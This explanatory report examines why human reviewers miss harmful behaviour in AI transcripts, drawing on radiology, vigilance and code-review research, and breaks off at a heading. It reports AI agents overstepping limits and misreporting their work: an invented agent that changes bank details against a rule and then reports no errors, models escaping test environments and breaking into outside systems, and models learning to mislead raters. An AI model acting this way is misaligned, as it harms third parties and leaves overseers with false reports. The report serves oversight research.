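# Why human reviewers miss harmful behavior that is plainly visible in AI transcripts

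## What counts as a miss, and how misses are measured

A miss occurs when a human reviewer accepts a faulty or harmful AI output. A reviewer is anyone who reads what a model has written or done in order to judge it, from a paid rater to a programmer checking code. Developers rely on these reviews to train models and to find out how they behave, both before and after release. Reviewers read a transcript, which is the full record of what someone asked the model, what it wrote and, if the model works as an agent (a program that acts by itself, for instance by running commands or editing files), the actions it took and their results. Many misses involve faults that were plainly visible in the transcript.

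In an invented case, a bookkeeper asks an agent to merge duplicate supplier records in the firm's accounting system, and adds that nobody may change a supplier's bank details without phoning the supplier first. Over a 31-step transcript, the agent finds fourteen duplicate pairs and merges them one by one. At step 19, the two records for a paper merchant have different account numbers. The agent keeps the newer number, which arrived by email that morning, and writes it to the payments table. The system returns "1 row updated", as it does after every other merge. The transcript contains no phone call to the supplier, but in its closing message the agent reports fourteen duplicates merged and no errors.

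The rule is near the top of the page and the breach is at step 19. Review can still fail at five points:

1. Nobody opens the transcript, because the firm's agents produce thousands a week and people read only a sample.
2. A reviewer opens it, reads the request and the closing message, and never looks at step 19.
3. The reviewer's eyes pass over step 19, but the new account number does not register among thirteen harmless merges that look just like it.
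4. The reviewer notices the new number and decides that it is fine, perhaps because newer data is usually right.
5. The reviewer thinks the change was wrong, but the rating form has no place to say so, or the comment goes to someone who does nothing about it.

These misses have different remedies. If nobody opened a transcript, the problem is coverage, and more careful reading will not fix it. The gap in coverage can be very wide. An early case study in *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), produced 6,390 agent runs on hacking exercises, many with transcripts as long as a novel. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) calls reading everything impractical for large collections. It advises sampling and, for some transcripts, looking only at the start and the end, which would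 always skip step 19. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of how AI agents persuade and pressure one another, paid annotators needed between 10 and 40 minutes per transcript. At that pace, one person would need about 14 to 55 working years to read the 141,006 test runs behind *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a report by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

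Anyone who counts every fault that got through review as a miss will include some that a reviewer noticed and reported. In 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, withdrew a model update that had made the model flatter its users. Before the launch, some expert testers had reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. The company launched anyway because its tests and early users' reactions were positive, and later called this the wrong decision. Reported problems also go unfixed in code review. *Security Defect Detection via Code Review* (2023) examined 20,995 review comments from four open-source projects and found 614 that concerned security. Developers fixed most of the defects that reviewers raised. The main reasons for leaving the others were that the fix did not seem worth making at the time, or that the developer and reviewer disagreed.

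### Looking, recognizing and deciding

The distinction between not looking, not recognizing and misjudging comes from radiology. In a 1978 study, Harold Kundel and colleagues recorded the eye movements of clinicians searching chest x-rays for lung nodules, small round spots that can be early cancer. Brunyé, Drew and colleagues (2019) describe how Kundel's group sorted the misses in *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*. If the reader's gaze never settled within 2.8 degrees of the nodule, the researchers counted a search error. If it settled there for less than 600 milliseconds, they counted a recognition error, meaning the reader had the spot in view but failed to pick it out from the background. If it stayed longer, they counted a decision error, reasoning that the reader had picked out the spot and then dismissed it. About 30% of the misses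 were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors. Wu and Wolfe (2019) report in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* that a variety of other studies found similar proportions.

So in roughly seven misses out of ten, the reader had looked at the nodule. In *Detection or decision errors?*, Manning, Ethell and Donovan (2004) found an even higher share. Seven experienced radiologists read 120 chest images containing 81 nodules and missed 27.2% of them. The experimenters tracked the eyes of four of the seven on a subset of the images. These four had looked at every nodule they missed, for 3.1 seconds on average and for more than a second in 65% of the misses. The missed nodules were no harder to see than the ones the radiologists reported, scoring about the same on an index of conspicuity built from size, contrast, edge sharpness and surrounding clutter.

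The weakest part of this scheme is the line between recognition and decision, which rests on a single cut-off in gaze time. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, a review of errors in searches with several targets, objects that different abnormalities take different times to recognize. Asking readers where they looked would not help much either. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which people looked at a scene for three seconds and then clicked on twelve places where they thought they had looked. They did no better than when they guessed where somebody else would have looked. A reviewer's claim to have read a passage is therefore rather weak evidence that they did.

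The percentages for chest x-rays are unlikely to be the same for transcripts. A chest x-ray is one picture, while a long agent transcript is closer to a CT scan, a stack of images that the radiologist scrolls through. Wu and Wolfe suspect that search errors make up a larger share of the misses in CT scans, but they add that the right studies have not been done. They cite a finding that radiologists on average searched only 26% of the lung tissue in such scans, though that area contained 75% of the nodules. Text is also harder to check because a fault may not sit in one place, as a nodule does. The fault in the bookkeeper's transcript lies in the relation between step 19 and a much earlier sentence, so a reviewer who skipped that sentence could stare at step 19 for a minute and see nothing wrong. The order of the steps in reviewing does carry over from x-rays, since a person has to notice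 a fault before weighing it.

### Who reads transcripts, and why

Many reviewers produce training data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to imitate those ratings, and developers train the original model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. A miss does more damage than one bad answer, because the training rewards the behavior that raters miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) note in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that the ratings typically come from individuals working under time pressure, who take shortcuts and overlook subtle errors.

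Red-teamers, who try to provoke harmful behavior before a model's release, have to recognize from the transcript whether they succeeded. Code reviewers read changes to a program, written by a person or a model, before they are merged. Evaluators read the logs of agent tests because a pass-or-fail score doesn't show how the agent reached the result. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, give the example of two coding agents that both score zero on a task, one because of a small syntax error and the other because it deleted an entire branch of the project.

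Some people read transcripts to find out whether something has already gone wrong. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic searched its own security tests for cases where Claude had reached the internet from environments that should have been offline. It found three incidents where a model had broken into the systems of real organizations. Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed. Anthropic acknowledged that it and its testing partner could have reviewed the transcripts more thoroughly.

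### How researchers establish the truth

A researcher can say that a reviewer missed a flaw only if the researcher knows it was there. The most direct way to ensure this is to plant the flaw, such as a security hole in sound code or a false statement in a sound answer, and count the reviewers who find it. The researcher then knows exactly how many flaws there are to find. Some organizations also plant flaws to check on reviewers during ordinary work. However, planted flaws reflect the researcher's idea of a flaw. If they are more obvious than the ones models produce unprompted, reviewers will look better than they are. Reviewers who know they are in an experiment may also search harder than they would during ordinary work.

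Studies disagree on how much obviousness matters. In *Radiologic Decision Making And Physical Image Properties*, Kundel (1978) measured the conspicuity of simulated nodules and of real ones that clinicians had first missed and later detected, and found that readers' performance correlated with conspicuity. Manning and colleagues used their own index and found almost no correlation, but they acknowledged that their nodules may have been too similar to show one.

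A benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, can also establish the truth by stating the right outcome in advance. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) used simulated airline and shop customer service tasks, each with a list of the database changes the agent should make. In one airline task, the customer wants to cancel a reservation and the policy forbids it, but the agent cancels it anyway and the conversation ends politely. As in the bookkeeper's case, the forbidden action is in plain view in a transcript that reads smoothly. But answer lists contain mistakes too. Kirgis and colleagues reviewed the 50 airline tasks in an earlier, similar benchmark and found errors or ambiguities in 25.

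Where nobody planted the fault, researchers turn to gold labels, judgments by people with more time or skill than the reviewers under test. The reading task in the study by Wen and colleagues shows the usual arrangement. Three to five people without a time limit had settled the right answer to each question about a long passage. The reviewers then had three minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct. For programs, the reviewers had ten minutes, and the truth came from an average of 34 automatic tests per problem, written by people who were under no time pressure. (Wen and colleagues call a wrong answer that a reviewer approves a "false positive". It is what this section calls a miss, and readers who compare papers should check which way round each one counts.)

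Gold labels are reliable only if careful people agree on them, and often they do not. For *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), three human experts sorted 60 code-review comments into real bugs, valid suggestions and noise. Each pair of experts agreed on between 48% and 75% of the comments. Im and a second annotator independently judged 120 agent transcripts with the policy document in front of them. After meeting to align their criteria for whether the agent had followed the policy, they judged that question again and reached a kappa of only 0.306, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They had to settle 62 of the transcripts by discussion. When researchers score a reviewer against labels like these, they may count a miss where the reviewer agreed with the annotator whose judgment was not adopted.

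More time does not always solve this problem. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) read ordinary ChatGPT conversations and found difficult analytical questions, complex code and switches between languages. They concluded that a person may need to do extensive research to review a single transcript thoroughly, and that this is often feasible only with help from an AI.

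The remaining source of truth is later discovery, when harm comes to light in a transcript that someone passed or never opened. These natural misses matter most in practice, but people know least about them because a miss is counted only if somebody finds it. Suppose reviewers catch 80 harmful transcripts and a later search turns up five more. The hit rate looks like 94%. If another 15 remain undiscovered, the true rate is 80%, but nobody could tell that from the data.

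Users' complaints are little help in counting misses. Potts and Sudhof had an AI model label 100,000 conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 79% of those that went wrong, the user gave no overt sign of a problem, and the failure was plainly visible from the user's side in only 12%. Four newer models given a sample of the same requests failed much less often, but the great majority of their failures still drew no overt sign. Researchers who check automated searches also struggle to count misses. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) had people verify only the runs that their AI tool had flagged. They reported how many of the flags were right, for example 87% of 49 runs on one rubric, but not how many faults the tool had missed, because checking for misses in long transcripts is much harder.

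Anthropic's search shows that both the number of known incidents and the judgment of them can change. In August 2026 the company noticed that its July search had left out a set of transcripts, and in that set it found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts by machine and found nothing else as severe. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. After a fuller reading, and experiments that reran the models from points within the transcripts, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

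### Hit rates, false alarms and what lies behind them

Once we know which items are faulty, we can measure a reviewer's performance with two numbers. The hit rate is the share of faulty items that the reviewer flags, and the miss rate is one minus that. The false alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer flags. Neither means much alone, since a reviewer who flags everything has a hit rate of 100%.

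For a given hit rate and false alarm rate, the number of misses and false alarms depends on prevalence, the share of reviewed items that are truly faulty. If reviewers read 10,000 transcripts, of which 1% are harmful, with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%, they catch 80 harmful transcripts, miss 20, and wrongly flag 990 harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
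| Flagged | 80 | 990 | 1,070 |
| Passed | 20 | 8,910 | 8,930 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The reviewers catch 80 of the 100 harmful transcripts and miss 20. They also raise 990 false alarms, so only about 7.5% of their flags are correct, and someone has to recheck 1,070 transcripts to confirm the 80. Their overall accuracy is 89.9%, lower than the 99% a reviewer would score by passing every transcript unread.

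Accuracy is plainly the wrong measure here, and signal detection theory offers better ones. Psychologists use it for any task in which a person must tell a signal from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed it for people who check AI output, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) builds on their proposal, while treating separately whether the relevant cues are accessible to the overseer at all and whether the overseer then notices them. The theory assumes that every item gives the reviewer some amount of evidence of a fault, that faulty items give more on average, and that the reviewer flags an item once the evidence passes some threshold. Two quantities follow, with formulas that *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets out for people who check AI-assisted work:

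d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The first quantity, d', measures sensitivity, which is how well the reviewer tells faulty items from sound ones, regardless of how readily they flag. A d' of 0 means the reviewer is guessing. The second, c, is the criterion, which is how much evidence the reviewer wants before flagging. A c of 0 is neutral, and higher values mean the reviewer is more reluctant to flag. In the example, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28, which gives a d' of about 2.1 and a c of about 0.2.

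If the same reviewers, with the same d', become more reluctant to flag transcripts and wrongly flag only 1% of sound ones, their hit rate falls to about 42%. Their false alarms drop from 990 to 99 and nearly a third of their flags are right, but they miss 58 out of 100 harmful transcripts. Their accuracy rises to 98.4%, although their ability to tell harmful transcripts from sound ones has not changed. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that when a tool assists people's decisions, a change in how it presents its advice can shift their threshold, and that accuracy alone will not reveal the shift.

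Which criterion is right depends on what the errors cost. The best rule is to flag an item when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a faulty item as from a sound one, where

β = (share of sound items ÷ share of faulty items) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

and each cost is the difference from having decided correctly. The reviewers who caught 80 were flagging at a β of about 1.6. With 99 sound transcripts for each harmful one, that makes sense if a miss costs about 62 times as much as a false alarm, which seems reasonable when the false alarm wastes half an hour and the miss sends a supplier's money to a thief. Kirgis and colleagues recommend leaning the same way in searches for rare disasters, such as an agent that deletes a database: a person can easily dismiss a false alarm of that sort, so the search should keep misses to a minimum. Reviewers do not set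 their criterion by formula, of course, and it tends to drift as faults get rarer.

Some studies ask reviewers to rate their suspicion instead of answering yes or no. These studies can report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen faulty item gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If the evidence for faulty and sound items follows two bell curves of equal width, a d' of 2.1 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.93. Im cites a study of 9,876 agent transcripts in which AI judges picked out the failed ones with an AUROC of at most 0.65, or a d' of roughly 0.5. The AUROC does not depend on prevalence or criterion, so a value of 0.93 is compatible with the table above, where more than nine flags in ten are wrong.

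All these figures are unreliable when there are few faults to find, and review experiments often have only a handful per person. A reviewer who finds all five of five planted flaws has a hit rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of flaws, giving 5.5 out of 6, or 92%. That makes d' computable, but a single miss would have lowered the corrected rate to 75%, so *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends estimating sensitivity across several checking tasks.

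## Limited attention and long material

People who read for meaning can skip lines and still get the gist. A reviewer looking for faults has to remember the rules of the task (such as the bookkeeper's rule about phoning suppliers), compare every statement or action with those rules and with what came earlier, and keep doing this through long stretches where nothing is wrong. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022), a study of code review, describes an experiment by Baum and colleagues on working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. Programmers with more working memory were better at finding faults whose evidence was scattered across several places, but the link was weak for other faults.

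Evidence in long agent transcripts is scattered across many steps. For *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 failed agent runs, averaging 156 steps, and asked annotators to mark the step where the decisive error entered. Typically, another 48 steps followed it. In one run of 223 steps, an agent planning a trip with a $1,200 budget read a nightly lodging price of $317 as the price for two nights. A checking agent approved the budget, and the managing agent later corrected a different sum but not this one. Flights and lodging alone came to $1,230, but the final itinerary gave no lodging price, so a reviewer who read only the end would not have seen that the trip was over budget.

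### The vigilance decrement

Attention also fades during a long watch, and psychologists call the resulting decline in detection the vigilance decrement. According to *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, Norman Mackworth first studied it systematically during the Second World War, after noticing that radar operators detected less the longer they watched. In his clock test, people watched a pointer move round a dial in small regular steps and responded when it made a double step. Klein and Feltmate (2025) review the 75 years of research that followed in *The vigilance decrement*. Mackworth's watchers clearly missed more double steps after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging them to be especially attentive did not. In a later experiment with a similar clock,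 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced it.

The decline occurs in many tasks. See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell by an average of roughly 0.71 standard deviations between the first and last parts of a session. Tasks that used letters, digits or other symbols are closer to reading, and in the largest group of these the average drop was 0.47.

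Psychologists still disagree about why watchers miss targets. A watcher may lose sensitivity, adopt a stricter criterion, or stop attending for a while. The first two are hard to tell apart because people in these tasks raise so few false alarms. For example, a watcher who reports 80% of targets and 0.1% of non-targets has a sensitivity (d') of about 3.9. If this watcher only becomes stricter and the hit rate drops to 60%, the false alarm rate drops to about 0.01%. In a test with 200 non-targets, both false alarm rates will usually be measured as zero. The experimenter sees fewer hits and no change in false alarms, and wrongly concludes that sensitivity has fallen.

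Klein and Feltmate describe a reading task by Thomson and colleagues in which participants responded to words for four-legged animals. For one group, some of the other words named creatures without four legs, to tempt people into false alarms. On the four-legged animals and these lures alone, participants became more reluctant to respond over time, but their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell the two apart, did not decline. Other researchers dispute how widely this result applies, and a reanalysis of a large data set attributed an apparent loss of sensitivity to lapses of attention. Klein and Feltmate think several explanations are partly true. Lapses are perhaps the most worrying for transcript reviewers, because someone whose mind has wandered will miss obvious harmful behavior as easily as subtle behavior.

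These findings may not apply well to saved transcripts, because the double step on Mackworth's clock is gone in a moment, whereas a reviewer can go back to a sentence. Donald Broadbent, who surveyed the field in 1971, concluded that detection does not decline when the signals stay in view. The clock test is therefore a better model of watching an agent's actions live than of reading a finished log. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) reports a consistent result for written text. Judges compared pairs of texts to decide which a human had written, and they got neither better nor worse over a session. However, they were looking for signs of AI use, which is a different task from looking for faults.

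### Skimming and stopping early

Reviewers can also miss things because they choose not to read them. The judges in that experiment saw a 150-word preview of each text and could open the rest, but they usually decided from the preview. Radiologists also skip material. *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream* cites estimates that they inspect only about half of an image before declaring it clear, and that 24% to 36% of the lesions they miss in mammograms are in areas they never searched.

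*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which three researchers rated answers from four chatbots in three rounds. One request was for a spring trip to Japan to see the cherry blossom, with travel possible only in mid-May. The answer recommended three blossom festivals that would be over by then, and mentioned only at the end that the blossom has usually finished by mid-May. The raters rarely reported misplaced information of this kind. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on skimming and on surface cues such as the number of references. The study is small, and both the tasks and the rating forms changed between rounds, so it is unclear how much of this change came from tiredness.

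A reviewer who finds one fault may then miss the next. Radiologists call this satisfaction of search. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* traces the name to a researcher called Tuddenham. It reflects the original explanation, that the first find satisfied the searcher, who stopped looking. Kevin Berbaum and colleagues later tested this and found that radiologists did not stop early, but a newer study has reopened the question. In *Satisfaction of search* (2026), Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues hid semi-transparent happy and angry faces in photographs of natural scenes. Some scenes held one conspicuous face, some one faint face and some both. The results suggested that people ended their search early after a first find.

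In *Great expectations*, an experiment with 84 people, two groups given different instructions found both targets in 56% and 53% of the images that contained two. Those rates alone don't show that finding one target made people miss the other, because a searcher who finds each target 75% of the time, without one find affecting the other, would also find both in 56% of cases. Measuring the effect requires comparing how often people find a target after finding another with how often they find the same kind of target when it appears on its own.

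Studies of code review have so far not shown that finding one bug makes reviewers miss others. Fregnan and colleagues planted two unrelated bugs in a code change and gave it to 106 people, mostly software developers. Of the 52 who found the first bug, 26 (50%) also found the second, compared with 24 of the 54 (44%) who missed the first. This comparison could hide a modest effect, because good reviewers tend to find both bugs and no group reviewed the code with only the second bug in it. Fregnan and colleagues also cite an experiment by Spadini and colleagues in which an existing comment about one bug did not lead reviewers to overlook bugs of other kinds.

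Agent transcripts usually contain several errors, so a reviewer who stops after finding one may miss the others. In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), experts annotated 148 agent transcripts and found 841 errors, an average of 5.68 per transcript. Finding one error is enough if the reviewer only has to accept or reject the whole transcript. But if the reviewer finds a formatting slip, marks it as minor and moves on to the next transcript, they may miss a harmful action twenty steps later.

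### What code inspections show about speed and size

The longest record of people searching text for faults comes from software inspection, in which colleagues read a program line by line before anyone runs it. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) collects the classic figures on reading speed. In one study, inspectors found faults in 1.6% of lines when they read 50 lines an hour, but in only 0.6% when they read 200. In another, the share fell from 3.7% at 150 lines an hour to 0.8% at 750.

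These numbers also help explain why people read too fast. At 50 lines an hour, a rate of 1.6% comes to 0.8 faults per hour. At 200 lines an hour, the lower rate still comes to 1.2. In the second study, slower readers found about 5.6 faults an hour and faster readers about 6. If the code was comparable, the fast readers found slightly more faults per hour but missed far more, and a manager who counts faults found per hour would see nothing wrong.

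However, most of these studies did not assign a reading speed, so the faster reviewers may have been reading simpler code, which is quicker to read and has fewer faults to find. *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020) reports that in one organization programmers checked their own code at over 700 lines an hour and found 14% of the defects, while colleagues inspecting at a little over 200 lines an hour found 68%. That gap reflects both speed and the difference between checking one's own work and someone else's. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* recommends reviewing at most 400 lines at a time, preferably 200, at under 500 lines an hour. Its data are observational and come from a company that sells review tools. It measures defects found per line, but the total number of defects was unknown.

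Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, offer better evidence that slower reading catches more. They analyzed two data sets, of 371 and 246 programs, from programmers who reviewed their own work under a standard process, and controlled statistically for other influences. Programmers who reviewed 200 lines an hour or fewer caught more than half of the defects in their code. Slower reading therefore probably does help, though the size of the benefit is uncertain. Even careful people miss a lot, and according to Panko, individuals usually catch fewer than half of the defects in real inspections.

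*A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) puts the best rate for inspecting documents at about one 300-word page an hour. Adults read ordinary prose nearly fifty times as fast, at about 240 words a minute.

One good experiment supports the effect of size. Fregnan and colleagues spread a code change over five files of 44 to 63 lines each. They put one bug in the first file and another in the last, and swapped the two bugs for half of the participants. When the bug was an unhandled borderline case, 34 of 56 participants (61%) found it in the first file and 18 of 50 (36%) found it in the last. For the other bug, a missing command, the rates were 52% and 43%, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Most of them said file position had not affected them.

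That was a small change by professional standards. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, looked for the same pattern in 330,343 real code changes. Each additional file in a change lowered the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7%, so ten more files would lower them by about 60%. The effect on quality was less clear. Later bug fixes touched 56.7% of files listed first and 61.5% of files listed thirtieth. Changes of around ten files did best, better than very small ones. Review tools sort files alphabetically, so files listed late may also differ in kind. A later bug fix in a file does not prove that the reviewer missed that bug.

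There is less evidence on how long a session should last. Panko repeats long-standing professional advice that inspections should last no more than two hours. Mackworth's half hour would suggest a much shorter limit, but it comes from a task in which the signals vanish.

### The length of model output

Researchers have only begun to test how the length of a model's output affects the people who check it. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 24 professionals 15 reasoning problems, each with an AI answer of 42 to 150 words. In seven of the answers, the researchers had changed the conclusion but not the reasoning, so the last line contradicted the steps above it. They estimated that participants rejected 25% of the short wrong answers, 54% of the medium ones and 31% of the long ones. These results do little to establish a best length, because each problem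 had only one answer, which left two or three wrong answers per length group, and some problems may have been harder than others. More important, participants accepted most of the short and long wrong answers, even though each contradicted itself within 150 words.

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found that models make more factual errors as their answers grow, because they run out of reliable information and add speculative detail. A rater who catches the same share of errors in long and short answers will therefore miss more of them in the long ones, even without counting raters' tendency to reward length itself.

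It is less clear that length makes people read less accurately. For *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked the errors in longer and shorter machine-written texts. On a scale from 0 to 1, their marks overlapped by 0.34 in the longer texts and 0.28 in the shorter ones, so agreement was poor for both but no worse for the longer texts. Long documents can still contain many errors after experts have read them. *To Err Is Human* (2025) ran an AI checker over 60 published AI papers, and researchers confirmed 263 of the mistakes it flagged, an average of more than four per paper, and considered 86 of them substantive.

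### A time budget

In *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of agents that search for information, failed runs averaged 73 messages and 65,100 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 49,000 words, the length of a short novel. Suppose a company's agents produce 1,000 transcripts of this length a week, and it employs five reviewers to check them, each of whom can read for 25 hours a week. The team then has 125 hours, or seven and a half minutes per transcript.

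The first two rows below are based on how long annotators took to review two other sets of transcripts. Zhang and colleagues' annotators typically took 30 to 40 minutes per transcript, with AI summaries to help them navigate. The transcripts in *TRAIL* took 110 to 120 minutes each, including verification by a second person. Neither set matches the transcripts considered here in length, so the two rows are rough estimates.

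| Pace | Time per transcript | Hours for 1,000 | Read in a week by five people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' annotators | 35 minutes | 583 | 214 |
| Deshpande and colleagues' annotators | 115 minutes | 1,917 | 65 |
| Ordinary reading, 240 words a minute | 3.4 hours | 3,400 | 37 |
| Document inspection, 300 words an hour | 163 hours | 163,000 | fewer than 1 |

At ordinary reading speed, the team covers under 4% of the transcripts, and the company would need 136 reviewers to cover them all. The annotators' 35 minutes would not be enough to read a 49,000-word transcript. If the five reviewers opened every transcript, they would have seven and a half minutes for each and would have to read 6,500 words a minute. In practice, they would skim or leave most of the transcripts unread.

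*SearchAuditor* itself calls unguided reading from end to end "prohibitively slow". Its annotators began from passages that an AI model had marked as suspicious.

### Whether more time is enough

The inspection figures suggest that slowing down helps, at least when people have been reading too fast to check each line. None of the studies of model output described here tested this directly by giving comparable reviewers different time limits on the same material, so their evidence is weaker. In the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, participants who spent longer on the review were no more likely to find either bug. But they chose their own pace, and those who struggled may have taken longer, which could hide any benefit of extra time. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, judges who opened both texts in full made almost exactly the same choices overall as the whole group, most of whom had seen only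 the previews.

Reviewing long transcripts remains difficult even with generous time limits. Zhang and colleagues' annotators knew that every run had failed, which an ordinary reviewer does not. When two of them independently looked for the step that caused the failure, they chose the same step in 40.3% of cases and steps more than 20 apart in 38.1%. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three trained annotators examined every step of long agent runs and had to give evidence for each error they marked. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.538. The experts behind *TRAIL* had nearly two hours per transcript, but *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) still found systematic problems in their annotations, including written reasons that contradicted the passages they had marked.

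Some of this disagreement is about which of several errors was decisive, and does not mean that anyone overlooked an error. More time mainly prevents the misses that come from not looking. Manning's radiologists had already looked at the nodules they missed, so a longer look might not have helped. Sometimes the deciding fact is not in the transcript. The search results in the trip-planning run listed lodging prices without stating whether they were per night, so a reviewer had to know the pricing rule from another source to see that step 73 was wrong.

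## Rare faults and growing trust

People miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, even if nobody rushes them. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), using pictures somewhat like airport baggage x-rays. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later experiments that found the same effect with letters, road hazards, baggage scans, mammograms and skin lesions.

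The effect also seems to occur in real work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary workload of a hospital's screening service over nine months, so that only about 1% of the cases the radiologists read contained cancer. The fourteen radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half of the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the fifteen cancers missed in the clinic.

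Apart from the difference in prevalence, the radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. False alarms were also somewhat more common in the laboratory (27%) than in the clinic (20%), though that difference could be due to chance. Calculated from these averages, d' was about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, so the radiologists may have been both less sensitive and more reluctant to flag in the clinic.

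The rarity of each kind of fault may matter, not just the rarity of faults overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If 1% of a company's transcripts are harmful and twenty kinds of harm are equally common, each kind appears in about one in 2,000 transcripts.

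*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found the effect among people who label images for AI systems. Combining several people's judgments usually reduced both misses and false alarms, but it did not reduce misses at 10% prevalence, where individuals in one of the experiments missed more than half of the targets. A majority vote raises a miss rate that is already above half. If seven people each miss 55% of faults independently, the majority misses 61%.

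### A stricter criterion

The leading explanation is that people want more evidence before they report something they rarely see. The formulas for d' and c given earlier can be turned round to show what this does to misses:

hit rate = Φ(d'/2 − c)

false alarm rate = Φ(−d'/2 − c)

Here Φ is the inverse of z and converts a distance on the bell curve back into a rate. The reviewers in the earlier example, who caught 80 of 100 harmful transcripts, had a d' of 2.12 and a criterion of 0.22. If their criterion rises to 1.0 and their d' stays the same, their hit rate falls from 80% to Φ(1.06 − 1.0), or 52%, and their false alarm rate falls from 10% to Φ(−1.06 − 1.0), or 2%.

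| In 10,000 transcripts, 100 of them harmful | c = 0.22 | c = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful transcripts missed | 20 | 48 |
| False alarms | 990 | 195 |
| Share of flags that are right | 7.5% | 21% |
| Accuracy | 89.9% | 97.6% |

The reviewers now miss more than twice as many harmful transcripts, but their manager sees only fewer false alarms and higher accuracy.

Becoming stricter is reasonable if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. A reviewer flags a transcript when the evidence ratio reaches β = e^(d' × c), which is 8.3 for the stricter reviewers. With 99 sound transcripts for each harmful one, that threshold makes sense if a miss is about 12 times as bad as a false alarm, compared with 62 times for the original criterion. A reviewer who only wanted to be right as often as possible would set c at about 2.2 and miss 87 of the 100 harmful transcripts. Evans and colleagues likewise consider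 it sensible in most of life to doubt that one has seen something rare, such as a flying saucer, but risky in cancer screening.

The largest synthesis of these experiments, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), supports the idea of a shifted criterion. It pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between searches where targets were present about half the time and searches where they were rare, usually present 2% to 5% of the time. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting a target was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. Professionals such as radiologists and airport security officers shifted their criterion no less reliably than novices.

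The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which often happens when researchers do not publish weak results. Caruso and colleagues also had the necessary data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified.

### Giving up early and pressing the wrong key

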